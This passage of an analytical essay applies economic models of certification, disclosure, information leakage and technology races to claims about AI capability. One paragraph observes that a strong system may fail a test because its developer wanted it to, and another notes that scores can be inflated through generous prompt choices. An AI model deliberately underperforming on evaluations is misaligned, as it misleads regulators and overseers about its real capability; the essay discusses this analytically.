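To see why, suppose senders know q and the certifier charges a flat fee. If it publishes exact scores for a fee f, only systems above 2f apply, for the reason just given, so it earns f(1 − 2f) per sender, which is at most 1/8. Now suppose its certificate means only that q is above zero. The receiver estimates q at 0.5 for certified systems and assumes any uncertified system is the worst possible, so nearly every sender will pay almost 0.5. The certifier earns about four times the most it could earn by publishing exact scores, and the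 receiver learns practically nothing. The senders are worse off than they would be without the certifier, because the receiver would then estimate q at 0.5 for all of them without their paying a fee.

The scheme depends on the receiver treating the lack of a certificate as strong evidence against whoever lacks one. If nobody applied, the lack of a certificate would not be informative, so nobody would need to apply.

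Competition between certifiers can undo this result, and Lizzeri shows that it can lead to full revelation. In the example, a second certifier could offer exact scores for a small fee. A system at 0.9 would switch because it would rather have its own score than share an average of 0.5. The average of the remaining systems would then fall, and the next strongest would switch too. Competition can also reveal exact information when every certifier reports only pass or fail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite a model with a great many certifiers, each with its own pass mark. Each firm goes to the strictest certifier whose test it can pass, so its choice reveals its level.

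A monopoly certifier may want to reveal more than Lizzeri's does if better information creates value that it can capture. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) study sellers that only partly know their own quality. Their certifier fully reveals what sellers already know but limits new testing. In their main example, a seller's chance of having a good product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its revenue is the square of the chance that the buyer assigns. The certifier does no testing and sells an empty certificate at every price from 0 to 1, and the buyer sees which price the seller paid. Each seller pays a price equal to the square of its own chance, which earns the certifier 1/3 on average, compared with 1/4 if it sold a single empty certificate to everyone. The sellers' honesty is fragile because each would make zero profit at any price.

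The result matters for AI because developers often don't know what their systems can do until someone works hard to elicit it. Under this model, a monopoly certifier would be good at revealing what developers already believe but would do too little of the testing that could prove them wrong.

### An examiner that wants to inform the public

Nonprofit bodies that exist to inform consumers also report coarsely, and a profit motive cannot explain that. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the certifier wants only to make the public's estimates as accurate as possible, which means minimizing the mean squared error, the average squared gap between q and the public's estimate. The certifier measures q perfectly, charges nothing and commits to a grading scheme. The sender knows q and decides whether to apply. Applying takes time and trouble, which the model represents as c.

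With exact grading, only systems above 2c apply for certification. The public is wrong only about the rest, which it estimates at c, so the mean squared error is 2c³/3.

With a pass mark at p, the public estimates the capability of systems that pass at (1 + p)/2 and of the others at p/2. These estimates differ by one half for any p, so every system that can pass will apply as long as the cost c is at most 0.5. The most informative mark is 0.5, which leaves an error of 1/48. The error under exact grading, 2c³/3, reaches 1/48 at c ≈ 0.315, and above that cost pass-or-fail grading informs the public better.

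Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider honours grading, which reports exact scores for the best systems and a plain pass for those in the middle. In this example, the pass mark is c and exact scores start at 2c, so the error falls to c³/6, a quarter of the error under exact grading for any value of c.

With no certifier, the error would be 1/12. The table shows how much of that error remains under each scheme and what share of systems are submitted for certification.

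| Cost of applying, c | Exact grading | Best pass mark | Honours grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% left, 80% apply | 25% left, 50% apply | 0.2% left, 90% apply |
| 0.2 | 6% left, 60% apply | 25% left, 50% apply | 2% left, 80% apply |
| 0.3 | 22% left, 40% apply | 25% left, 50% apply | 5% left, 70% apply |
| 0.4 | 51% left, 20% apply | 25% left, 50% apply | 13% left, 60% apply |
| 0.5 | 100% left, none apply | 25% left, 50% apply | 25% left, 50% apply |

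Pass-or-fail reporting tells the public more about middling systems because it gives their developers a reason to apply. Suppose certification costs 0.4. If examiners report exact scores, the developer of a system at 0.6 would net 0.2 by applying and 0.4 by staying away. If they report only whether a system meets a pass mark of 0.5, the system shares an estimate of 0.75 with much stronger ones, so its developer would net 0.35 by applying and 0.25 by staying away. The developer therefore applies, and the public learns that the system is in the upper half. The public loses detail about the strongest systems but learns something about many that would otherwise have gone uncertified.

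Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying has a cost, exact grading is never the most informative scheme, and the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honours. Which of the two is more informative depends on how common strong systems are. If the frequency of systems of quality q is proportional to 1 − q, so that weak systems are more common, pass-fail is more informative than honours once the cost exceeds about 0.41. If the frequency is proportional to q, so that strong systems are more common, exact grading attracts no applicants at costs above one third, while a pass mark can attract them at costs up to two thirds.

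Several grades can be best when the public already regards some firms more highly than others. An unknown firm may find a middling grade well worth seeking, while a firm with a good reputation may not. By this logic, a framework for both leading and obscure AI developers might need more than one threshold.

Competition between certifiers can make the public less informed in this model, but not in Lizzeri's. If c is 0.4 and a second certifier offers exact scores alongside the first one's pass mark, the strongest systems switch to the second. The average of those left in the pass group falls, and applying soon stops being worthwhile for systems in the middle. In the end, grading is exact but only a fifth of systems apply, and the public's error doubles. Harbaugh and Rasmusen rule this out by assuming that certifiers who want to inform the public would not compete this way.

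### When the sender picks the test in private

A sender may also choose among certifiers' tests, or run its own, and disclose the result only if it is favorable. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a seller that does not know its quality at first, picks a test, and can hide a bad result by claiming the test produced no result. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result.

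They find that the seller's only stable choice is the test with the lowest price after silence, which they call the minimum principle. Suppose buyers expect test A and pay 0.45 when the seller stays silent, but would pay only 0.41 if they knew it had taken test B. If buyers could see which test the seller chose, it would receive 0.5 on average with either one, because buyers' prices are right on average. But buyers can't see the choice, so a seller that secretly switches to B still gets 0.45 when it stays silent, and it averages more than 0.5. Buyers should therefore expect B instead of A.

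The price buyers pay when a seller shows no test result depends only on which results the seller would hide. Grading the disclosed results more finely doesn't change that price, so a pass-or-fail test can serve the seller as well as an exact one. If the pass-or-fail test is cheaper or more likely to produce a result, sellers will choose it.

Sellers will also set the pass mark too low for the public's good. In Dye's example, with an even chance that the sender has a result, the seller's preferred pass mark is 0.41, the same as the estimate after silence. A system that barely passes is then credited with 0.71, although its actual value is about 0.41. The most informative mark is 0.62, halfway between the estimates that it produces for passing and for silence. At that mark the test removes 27 percent of the public's initial error, compared with 21 percent at the seller's preferred mark. DeMarzo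 and colleagues show that in general a regulator can make the market better informed by imposing a minimum standard above the one sellers choose. If testing costs money, a modest increase also reduces spending on tests, because fewer sellers take them.

A monopoly certifier sets a somewhat stricter standard than sellers would, but it prices many of them out. In one numerical example, the standard, expressed as the chance that the asset is good, rises from 43.9 to 46.6 percent, while the share of sellers tested falls from 47 to 30 percent.

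Two extensions are relevant to AI developers. First, a seller that already has private reasons for confidence may choose a harder test to set itself apart. Second, a seller chooses a harder test than it otherwise would if its payoff is convex in the buyers' estimate, and an easier one if its payoff is concave. A developer courting investors who pay most for the best model should therefore prefer harder tests, and one that mainly wants to avoid looking weak should prefer easier ones.

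### How a blunter test can leave the market better informed

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, reach a conclusion similar to Harbaugh and Rasmusen's, but derive it from the certifier's fee. In their model, neither the seller nor the buyers know the good's quality at first, and the good is worth something to the seller even if it doesn't sell. An AI developer is often in this position, since it can use a system internally.

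Suppose a good is worth q to buyers and 0.8q to its seller, so that on average it is worth 0.5 to buyers and 0.4 to the seller. A certifier that can measure q exactly could sell its test to every seller for 0.1. Asseyer and Weksler's formulas imply that it does better to charge 0.18 and sell to only 56 percent of sellers, because its revenue is the same but it pays for fewer tests. Since the other 44 percent are untested, buyers will pay 0.4 for an uncertified good, and a tested seller with a bad result can hide it and sell at that price. This option makes the test worth 0.18 to a seller.

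Now suppose a regulator makes the certifier report exact scores only above 0.8, and "below 0.8" otherwise. Goods below 0.8 average 0.4, so a seller with the low result gains nothing by hiding it. The certifier's most profitable fee falls to 0.1, and every seller buys the test and discloses the result. This coarser test removes 49 percent of the market's uncertainty, compared with 36 percent for the exact test.

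The result holds only if each test costs the certifier something and the certifier sets its own fee. If the regulator could also cap the fee, it would have less reason to make the test less informative. Information also has no social value in the basic model, because every good sells anyway and testing only uses up resources. Asseyer and Weksler note that this changes if buyers or sellers invest based on what they learn.

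### Who would certify an AI system

In these models, the case for coarse reporting depends on the motive the certifier is assumed to have. A commercial auditor that developers pay resembles the certifier in Lizzeri's model or in Asseyer and Weksler's. A nonprofit evaluator is closer to the one in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's. A developer that wants to convince customers or a regulator could use either kind.

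Two rival states would find it much harder to agree on an examiner, since each would have to trust it with access to its most sensitive systems. The rival may prefer to do the testing itself, with whatever limited access it can get. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) analyse a receiver that runs its own coarse test and also hopes the sender will volunteer evidence. If the receiver can announce its test in advance, it does best with a partly random pass mark. A middling sender that was sure to pass would keep quiet, because a pass alone would make it look stronger than it is. If it might fail, it has a reason to prove its exact level instead. The sender, by contrast, gains from a fixed and well-known threshold, which makes a vague proof look routine.

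### Whether anyone has to take part

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument applies only if senders can refuse to be tested. When a law compels testing, coarse grades don't bring in more participants and only discard information. Compulsory labels on consumer goods do seem to give more detail than voluntary ones. A government that can require AI developers to submit to testing therefore cannot justify asking for only pass-or-fail reports by saying they encourage participation, and would need another reason, such as keeping details from competitors. No authority can compel states in this way, so their participation is voluntary in practice.

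For pass-fail to beat exact grading, applying must also be a large burden on the sender. In the uniform example, the burden of being tested must be at least as great as the benefit to the sender of a 0.315 rise in the receiver's estimate, almost a third of the whole scale. The price of running tests on a leading model is unlikely to be nearly that great a burden, but exposing the model, its safeguards and its developer's methods to an outsider might be.

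But exposure probably harms a strong system more than a weak one, whereas Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that every sender loses the same amount. Suppose capability, q, runs from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 0.5, which makes passing worth 0.5. If being examined loses a system half of q or less, every system that can pass still applies. If it loses a system 0.6q, the strongest systems refuse, because a system at 1 would lose 0.6 to gain 0.5. Their absence lowers the estimate for systems that pass and raises it for those that stay silent, so the next strongest refuse as well, until nobody applies and silence is no longer a sign of low capability. This is the reverse of the usual unraveling, in which every sender ends up disclosing.

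### Bribes and borderline cases

A certifier may also sell a better result than the sender deserves. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner (2013) argue that vaguer grades make this less tempting. In their model, the certifier operates for many periods, while the producers change. Consumers discover a product's quality after buying it and abandon a certifier that has lied. If the certifier cares enough about future income, it can publish everything and remain honest. If it cares somewhat less, it can stay honest only by giving some good products the lower certificate. The two certificates then differ less in value, so producers will pay less for the better one.

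A pass mark reduces the largest possible bribe but makes small lies near the mark much more valuable. In the uniform example with exact grading, a sender could gain at most 1 from a false score, by passing off a system at 0 as one at 1. With a pass mark at 0.5, it could gain at most 0.5. But raising a score from 0.49 to 0.51 is worth 0.02 under exact grading and 0.5 under pass-fail. A change that small is also the hardest to detect, and in AI testing it might take only a slightly more generous choice of prompts or tools.

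Pollrich and Wagner's remedy also works only if customers eventually learn the truth. Companies that buy access to a model will learn whether it performs as promised, but a state that makes a concession because of an inflated certificate may never test the system, so the certifier risks little by lying to that state.

### Whether a strong system's owner wants to look strong

In the certification models, a higher estimate is generally better for the sender. But in the running example, the sender only needs the rival's estimate to reach 0.7, so a sender with a system at 0.95 gains nothing by distinguishing it from one at 0.75. The sender also has good reason to refuse an exact score if it would help the rival prepare a response.

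In the running example, the rival can also make worse decisions with more accurate estimates. Suppose the concession is worth more to the sender than a test costs. Under exact grading, only systems above 0.7 apply, and 34 percent of the rival's initial error remains. With a pass mark at 0.4, every system above 0.4 applies, and only 28 percent remains. The rival's estimates are better on average, but it now wrongly concedes to systems between 0.4 and 0.7. A rival that could choose the certifier's rule would do as well with a pass mark at 0.7 as with exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's measure suits a public that uses the estimate for many purposes, but for a single yes-or-no decision, where the pass mark is set matters more than how many apply.

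A sender may want to look weak, as when a developer whose regulator restricts dangerous systems wants a certificate that its system falls below the line. In principle, certification models still apply with the scale reversed. Developers of the least dangerous systems prove it first, and observers take silence as a sign of danger. But a certifier cannot measure weakness as reliably as strength, because a weak system cannot complete a task that is beyond it, while a strong one may fail because the examiner elicited it badly or its developer wanted it to fail. A pass on a demanding task is therefore good evidence of capability, but a fail is good evidence of its absence only if the examiner controlled the elicitation.

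A developer may want its investors to think its system is strong and its regulator to think it is harmless. A public certificate gives both the same information, so whether withholding it is a bad sign depends on which audience matters more to the developer.

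## Two-audience models: how much a coarse signal tells a rival

If a certificate that convinces customers or a regulator is public, rivals can see it too. In the running example, the receiver is the rival, so the sender cannot win a concession without revealing some information. How much it reveals depends on the measure, and common measures can rank the same two messages in opposite orders.

### One bit can be most of the answer

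A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a pass-or-fail report with its line at t carries on average

−t·log₂(t) − (1 − t)·log₂(1 − t) bits.

Another common measure is variance, the mean squared error used in the certification models. Before the report, it is 1/12. A pass leaves the rival with a range of width 1 − t, and a fail leaves a range of width t. A value spread evenly over a range has a variance equal to the width squared, divided by 12. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an average remaining variance of [t³ + (1 − t)³]/12, so the report removes a share 3t(1 − t) of the original variance.

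| What the sender reports | Average bits | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 0.4 | 0.97 | 72% |
| Line at 0.5 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Line at 0.7 | 0.88 | 63% |
| Line at 0.9 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Five equal bands | 2.32 | 96% |
| q to two decimal places | 6.64 | 99.99% |

The threshold at 0.4 carries about a seventh of the bits in a two-decimal score, but it removes almost three quarters of the variance. Dividing the range into k equal bands leaves 1/k² of the variance, so the first cut reveals far more than any later one. A framework with five evenly spaced levels leaves only 4% of the variance, so it hides very little by this measure.

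The line at 0.9 leaks little on average because nine systems in ten fail, and a fail barely changes the rival's estimate. A pass, however, moves that estimate from 0.5 to 0.95 and leaves only 1 percent of the variance. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show how to measure the information in a single result consistently with the average. For variance, the measure is the squared change in the estimate. A pass at 0.4 moves the estimate by 0.2 and scores 0.04, while a pass at 0.9 moves it by 0.45 and scores about 0.2, five times as much. A sender that sets its line before it knows q should care about the average, but a developer that already knows its system will pass should care about how much a pass would reveal.

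### How much secrecy a concession is worth

Suppose the concession is worth 1 to the sender, and each unit of variance that the report removes costs it λ. A line at t removes t(1 − t)/4 units. For lines from 0.4 upward, which all win when the system passes, the sender's average payoff is

(1 − t) − λt(1 − t)/4 = (1 − t)(1 − λt/4).

At 0.4 this is 0.6(1 − λ/10), and silence yields 0, so the line at 0.4 beats silence only if λ is below 10. The rival's total uncertainty is a variance of 1/12, so at λ = 10 a complete loss of secrecy would lower the sender's payoff by 10/12, or about 83 percent, of the value of a concession. A sender should therefore use the line unless full exposure would lower its payoff by more than that. Publishing q exactly wins the concession only 30 percent of the time and removes all the variance, so it beats silence only if full exposure would lower the payoff by less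 than 30 percent of the value of a concession.

If a sender thinks a threshold reveals too much to the rival for the concessions it wins, raising the threshold doesn't help. The variance removed per concession is t/4, which grows with t because raising the threshold loses concessions faster than it preserves secrecy.

Grouping the strongest systems with the weak ones can do better than a single threshold. Suppose an examiner certifies only systems between 0.5 and 0.9 and gives all others the same refusal. Certified systems average 0.7, so the rival concedes 40 percent of the time, and the scheme removes only 32 percent of the variance. At λ = 10, this scheme earns 0.13, while the line at 0.4 earns nothing. But it denies a certificate to a system at 0.95, whose developer would want to prove its strength some other way. The scheme therefore works only if the developer commits to it beforehand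 and has no other proof to offer.

### Why bits and variance are poor stand-ins for harm

These calculations treat every unit of variance as equally harmful, which is seldom true. Measuring leakage in bits has the same weakness. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two programs that handle a secret number. In a version with a 16-bit secret, the first program publishes the whole number if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise publishes only "1". The second always publishes the last three bits. The first leaks 2.17 bits on average and the second leaks 3. Yet an observer of the first program learns the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second can guess it correctly only one time in 8,192. A laboratory that publishes everything about one system in eight and nothing about the other seven is like the first program.

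Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision. Reduction in variance qualifies, because it measures how much news helps someone who must guess q and whose loss grows with the square of the error. A rival that adjusts its spending smoothly to match the sender's capability is roughly in that position. But for a rival with a yes-or-no choice, news has value only if it changes the choice. If the rival acts whenever it thinks some event is at least 50 percent likely, news that moves its estimate from 49 to 90 percent is valuable, while news that moves it from 51 to 90 percent is worth nothing because the rival would have acted anyway.

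Computer security researchers build this idea into a measure called g-leakage. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), the analyst specifies what the adversary gains from each action in each situation. The leak is how much the signal increases the gain the adversary can expect from its best action. For the concession alone, the line at 0.4 leaks nothing on average, because the rival does no better than it would without the test, even though the line removes 72 percent of the variance.

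A signal can hurt the sender when the rival also uses it for another decision. Suppose the rival will start a crash programme, which would hurt the sender, once its estimate of q reaches some level r. If r is 0.7 or lower, the sender can't win the concession without setting off the programme, because both decisions rest on the same estimate. If r is 0.8, the line at 0.4 wins the concession 60 percent of the time and never sets off the programme. Exact scores would set it off 20 percent of the time. A line at 0.9 would set it off 10 percent of the time, even though, measured by variance, it reveals less than half as much as the line at 0.4. Failing to reach the line can also hurt the sender, since "below 0.4" leaves the rival with an estimate of 0.2, which may be low enough to invite an attack.

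The rival's earlier knowledge matters just as much. A rival whose spies have already established that q is above 0.4 learns nothing from a pass at 0.4, while one whose spies have narrowed q down to either 0.3 or 0.9 learns the exact level. Earlier announcements add to this knowledge, so a series of coarse signals can reveal the sender's pace. To estimate how much it leaks, a sender therefore needs to know what the rival believes and what the rival might do, and it will usually know neither well.

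### A firm with investors and an opponent

Accounting theorists have studied a sender that faces a friendly and a hostile audience at once. In a model that Alfred Wagenhofer published in 1990, a firm knows its own value and wants investors to price it highly, but an opponent, such as a possible competitor, also sees what the firm discloses. If the opponent's estimate of the firm's value reaches a certain level, the opponent takes an action that costs the firm money. Accountants call this loss a proprietary cost of disclosure. The firm may publish its exact value or stay silent, but it can't lie.

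*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates Wagenhofer's results. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, by the usual unraveling argument, while complete silence never is. Sometimes there is also an equilibrium in which firms withhold both bad and moderately good news.

For example, suppose all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the opponent acts if it estimates a firm's value at 0.7 or more, and its action lowers the firm's payoff by 0.5. In one equilibrium, firms below 0.4 stay silent, firms between 0.4 and 0.7 publish, firms between 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent, and firms above 0.9 publish and accept the damage. The silent firms average 0.4, so the opponent leaves them alone, but it would act if the weak firms weren't silent too. A firm at 0.8 gets 0.4 by staying silent and would get only 0.3 by publishing.

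This concealment is possible only if the opponent's action would harm the firm enough. When the opponent's level is 0.7, the harm must be at least 0.495, about half of the whole scale. If it is smaller, the equations have no solution with concealment, so the unraveling argument applies and the opponent learns everything.

Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing, such as an auditor's fee, and finds that any such cost rules out full disclosure. The two costs also reinforce each other. In the example, an opponent's action that costs 0.3 alone would not keep any firm silent, and a publishing cost of 0.2 alone would silence only firms below 0.4. With both costs, it is an equilibrium for every firm to stay silent. An AI developer faces both costs if outside testing is expensive and competitors respond to the results.

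Neither version lets the firm make a vague but true statement, which would help it here. Suppose all firms above a cutoff just under 0.4 prove only that they are above it. The opponent's estimate stays just below 0.7, so it does not respond, and investors price each of these firms at almost 0.7. Even the best firm would get only 0.5 if it published its exact value. This works only if the audiences treat a vague proof as routine, as in Titova and Zhang's model, and if investors are satisfied with an estimate too low to provoke the opponent. A state that needs its rival's estimate to reach 0.7 cannot use this approach if the rival also responds at 0.7.

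Outsiders may also learn that a firm has a result without learning what it is. In *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider add this possibility to Dye's model, where a firm may have no result to show. If the firm has an even chance of having a result, investors have an even chance of hearing that a result is being withheld, and managers care only about the immediate reaction, the cutoff for disclosure drops from 0.41 to 0.30. It drops because investors who hear of a hidden result assume that it is bad. Managers who care about the longer term can wait and publish if word gets out, so leaks put less pressure on them. A rumour that a laboratory has tested a model and said nothing could likewise lead its customers to assume that the result was bad. A rival state trying to assess danger might conclude the opposite, since it has to consider that the sender may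 be hiding strength.

### News that discourages a rival and news that teaches it

In the cases so far, a higher estimate has made the opponent more hostile. In business it can also make a competitor retreat. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, studies two competing firms and finds that whether each would commit in advance to sharing what it learns depends on what the news is about and how the firms compete.

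| How the firms compete | News about demand for both firms' products | News about a firm's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing how much to produce | Conceal | Disclose |
| By choosing prices | Disclose | Conceal |

When firms choose output, a competitor that learns demand is strong produces more, which hurts the firm that shared the news. A competitor that learns the firm has low costs produces less, which helps the firm. When firms choose prices, the competitor raises its price on news of strong demand, which helps the firm, and cuts its price on news of low costs, which hurts it. A commitment to share or withhold news applies to bad news as well as good, but profit rises with the square of output or price, so the firm prefers the policy that lets it gain most from good news.

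Without commitment, the cases marked "conceal" in the table have very different outcomes. Firms that choose output would like to keep news about demand secret, but unraveling forces them to disclose nearly all of it. Firms that choose prices can hide most news about costs if their products are close substitutes. Darrough also finds that firms choosing output would both earn more if a regulator made them share news about demand, provided their products differ enough. Neither will share it voluntarily, because each earns more by concealing it, regardless of what the other does.

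A claim about AI capability contains both kinds of news. It reveals the sender's own advantage, which resembles news of low costs, and it reveals that such a system can be built, which is more like news about demand because everyone learns that the field is worth entering. A coarse signal hides some of the sender's advantage but, as with stealth aircraft, reveals feasibility almost completely. If a display of strength would make competitors retreat, a coarse signal may therefore hide the information the sender would benefit from revealing.

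Jansen (2005), in *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, puts discouragement and teaching into one model. A firm may have found a cheaper way to produce, and it competes with a single rival by choosing output. If it proves that it has the innovation, the rival expects tougher competition and cuts back. But a share s of the cost saving spills over to the rival, which makes the rival more efficient. Let b be the probability that the rival gives to the innovation when the firm says nothing. The innovator gains by disclosing if

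s < ½(1 − b).

The right-hand side is large when the rival doubts that the innovation exists, since proof then changes its mind most.

Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the firm has innovated. If it expects innovators to stay silent, its belief after silence, b, remains 0.4, and an innovator will disclose only if the spillover is below 0.3. If it expects innovators to disclose, it takes silence to mean the firm has failed, so b falls to 0 and an innovator will disclose at any spillover below 0.5. An innovator therefore always discloses when the spillover is below 0.3 and never does when it is above 0.5. Between those values, it may disclose or stay silent depending on what the rival expects, and there is a third equilibrium in which it discloses only some of the time. If the rival initially thought the chance of innovation was 80 percent, disclosure would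 be certain only for spillovers below 0.1.

Disclosure is all-or-nothing in this model, so the technology fixes s. A coarse signal gives the sender some control over s. A developer that proves its system passed a hard test, without showing how it built the system or elicited the result, conveys strength with a low s. For such a developer, withholding those details may matter more than rounding the score. But a rival that learns a result is feasible can still save money, because it learns which lines of research to drop.

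### Hiding a breakthrough before the race is over

A rival that learns how far ahead the sender is may also change its plans without learning anything about the technology. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to build a product. Each can build it with an old method or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and sell a licence, or keep it secret.

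Suppose building with the old method takes 12 years on average, finding the new method takes 6, and building with the new method takes another 2. A firm that knows nothing of its rival's progress does best to look for the new method, since 6 plus 2 is less than 12. But if it learns that its rival already has the new method, it has little time left and should gamble on a quick success with the old one. In the model, this gamble wins one race in seven, compared with one in eight if the firm keeps searching. The rival's disclosure therefore improves the firm's odds, even though it reveals only one fact and transfers no technology.

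In Kim and Poggi's model, the income from a licence can outweigh this loss. Patenting and licensing speed up both firms and let the discoverer collect a fee, but the other firm's better plan gives it a stronger alternative to buying, which lowers the fee. With the averages above, the model's formula implies that firms can sustain patenting and licensing if a rival that made the same discovery independently has at most an 80 percent chance of defeating the patent. If such challenges are more likely to succeed than that and the prize is large enough, both firms conceal what they find.

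No patent office enforces licences between rival states, so a state that reveals an interim breakthrough gets no fee to make up for helping its rival plan better. It would need some other return, such as a concession. In this model, the rival always keeps racing. If news of a breakthrough would make the rival give up, the state might want to announce it.

### Public and private talk

A sender with several audiences could tell each one something different in private. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study when private messages are more credible than public ones, for claims that nobody can check. Their sender knows which of two situations is true and talks to two receivers, each with two possible responses. The sender is credible in private if, in both situations, it prefers the receiver it is talking to to know the truth. To be credible in public, it only needs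 its combined gains and losses from the two receivers to favor the truth in both situations.

An AI developer may want to look strong to investors and weak to its regulator. Neither audience will then believe what it says in private, but in public it must make the same claim to both. Suppose looking strong is worth 3 in investment to a developer with a strong system and 2 to one with a weak system, while looking weak saves the strong developer 2 in regulatory costs and the weak one 3. Each then gains 1 more by telling the truth than by lying, so both audiences can believe the public claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on strong and weak developers preferring different claims. If looking strong were worth 3 and looking weak were worth 2 to both, weak developers would also claim to be strong, and neither audience could learn anything from the public claim.

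One audience can also spoil communication with the other. A firm might talk honestly to the capital market in private, but if it cares more about scaring off a possible entrant, nobody will believe its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and suggest that negotiations between heads of state could lose all real content if every statement were public. Two governments with some shared interest in avoiding a war might tell each other more about their AI systems privately than they could in front of investors, allies and voters.

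In the two-situation model, a sender that is credible to each audience separately is always credible to both together. McLean (2008) finds in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* that this can fail with three situations. Capability has many levels, so a developer that can speak frankly to each of two audiences in private may not be able to say the same things in public.

### When a public signal helps only one side

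In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether public information can help a defender without helping an attacker. In their model, an AI system that knows the true situation advises both sides at once, but a government agency or a developer could play the same role.

In one of their examples, public advice helps neither player. A defender and a rival each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if both pick the right one. If the adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average share rises from a half to three quarters. If the adviser tells both, each still averages a half.

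Selective disclosure does better in another game, which has four equally likely situations. The defender's choice alone decides who wins in two of them, and the attacker's choice alone decides the other two. If neither side knows the situation, each wins half the time. If both know it, each wins the situations it controls, which is also half. Suppose instead that the adviser reveals the exact situation only when the defender controls it, and otherwise says only that the attacker controls it. The defender then wins all of its own situations and, because the attacker must guess, half of the others, for a total of 75 percent.

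A practical version would be to publish only facts that defenders can use and attackers cannot, such as a software flaw that users have already fixed, but few facts help only defenders. Mattsson and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the defender's best public signal is computationally intractable even in a restricted class of security games.

In the example closest to a capability claim, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. If the attacker learns nothing, it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2. If an adviser on the defender's side can prove how strong the defender is, it does so when the defender is strong, which deters any attack and gives the defender 3. But the attacker then infers from silence that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender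 −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5 when its strength can be proved.

If the defender can commit to a coarse test, it could do better in this game than with either silence or proof. Suppose 80 percent of strong defenders and 40 percent of weak ones pass the test. After a pass, the attacker puts the chance that the defender is strong at two-thirds and is just willing to hold off. After a fail, it puts that chance at one quarter and is just willing to settle for a minor attack. The defender's average payoff rises to 2.6, while the attacker's stays at 1.5, the same as with no test, even though the attacker acts on what it learns. The scheme fails if the defender can also offer decisive proof, because a strong defender that failed the test would use it, and the attacker could again identify weak defenders by their silence.

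## Race and arms models: how a rival acts on what it learns

In a race to build a dangerous technology, a rival may respond to a leak by taking more risks, which could cause an accident that hurts both sides. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) examine how this risk depends on what two racing states know about each other.

### A race in which safety costs speed

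Each state in the model has a fixed capability x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is x − s. The winner implements the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η is enmity.

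A state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). The parameter m, decisiveness, measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 2, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and each state knows the other's capability, the model's equations give the following chances that the winner avoids a disaster.

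| Decisiveness, m | States equally capable | Capability gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 92% |
| 6 | 33% | 48% |
| 20 | 10% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% |

When luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by cutting safety, so even equally matched states are careful. As decisiveness rises, equally matched states give up nearly all their safety to get ahead, while a state with a clear lead can keep much of its own.

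Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this public knowledge with private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability. They find that public knowledge is less risky unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge at m = 6.

Under private knowledge, a weak state assumes it is probably behind and cuts safety, even if its rival is just as weak or too far ahead to catch. Public knowledge prevents some of these needless cuts, but two strong states also learn when they are close, and each then takes less care than it would have if it had expected to be ahead. With unlimited decisiveness, maximum enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 42 percent under public knowledge and 33 percent under private knowledge.

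In a third case, neither state knows even its own capability. This case is never riskier than private knowledge, because neither state knows that it is weak and needs to gamble.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman earlier modeled a race that the better performer always wins, and found that knowing a rival's capability could make it more dangerous. In a summary of their own work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say this danger disappears unless the race is highly decisive, though they caution against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs. They expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high when a technology builds on an existing one. By that reasoning, AI developers who improve systems mainly by scaling up known methods may be in the more dangerous kind of race, but nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

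Close races are dangerous in other models too. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and racing is most likely to prevail when they are nearly level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in that model lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

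### What happens if each state reveals only a band

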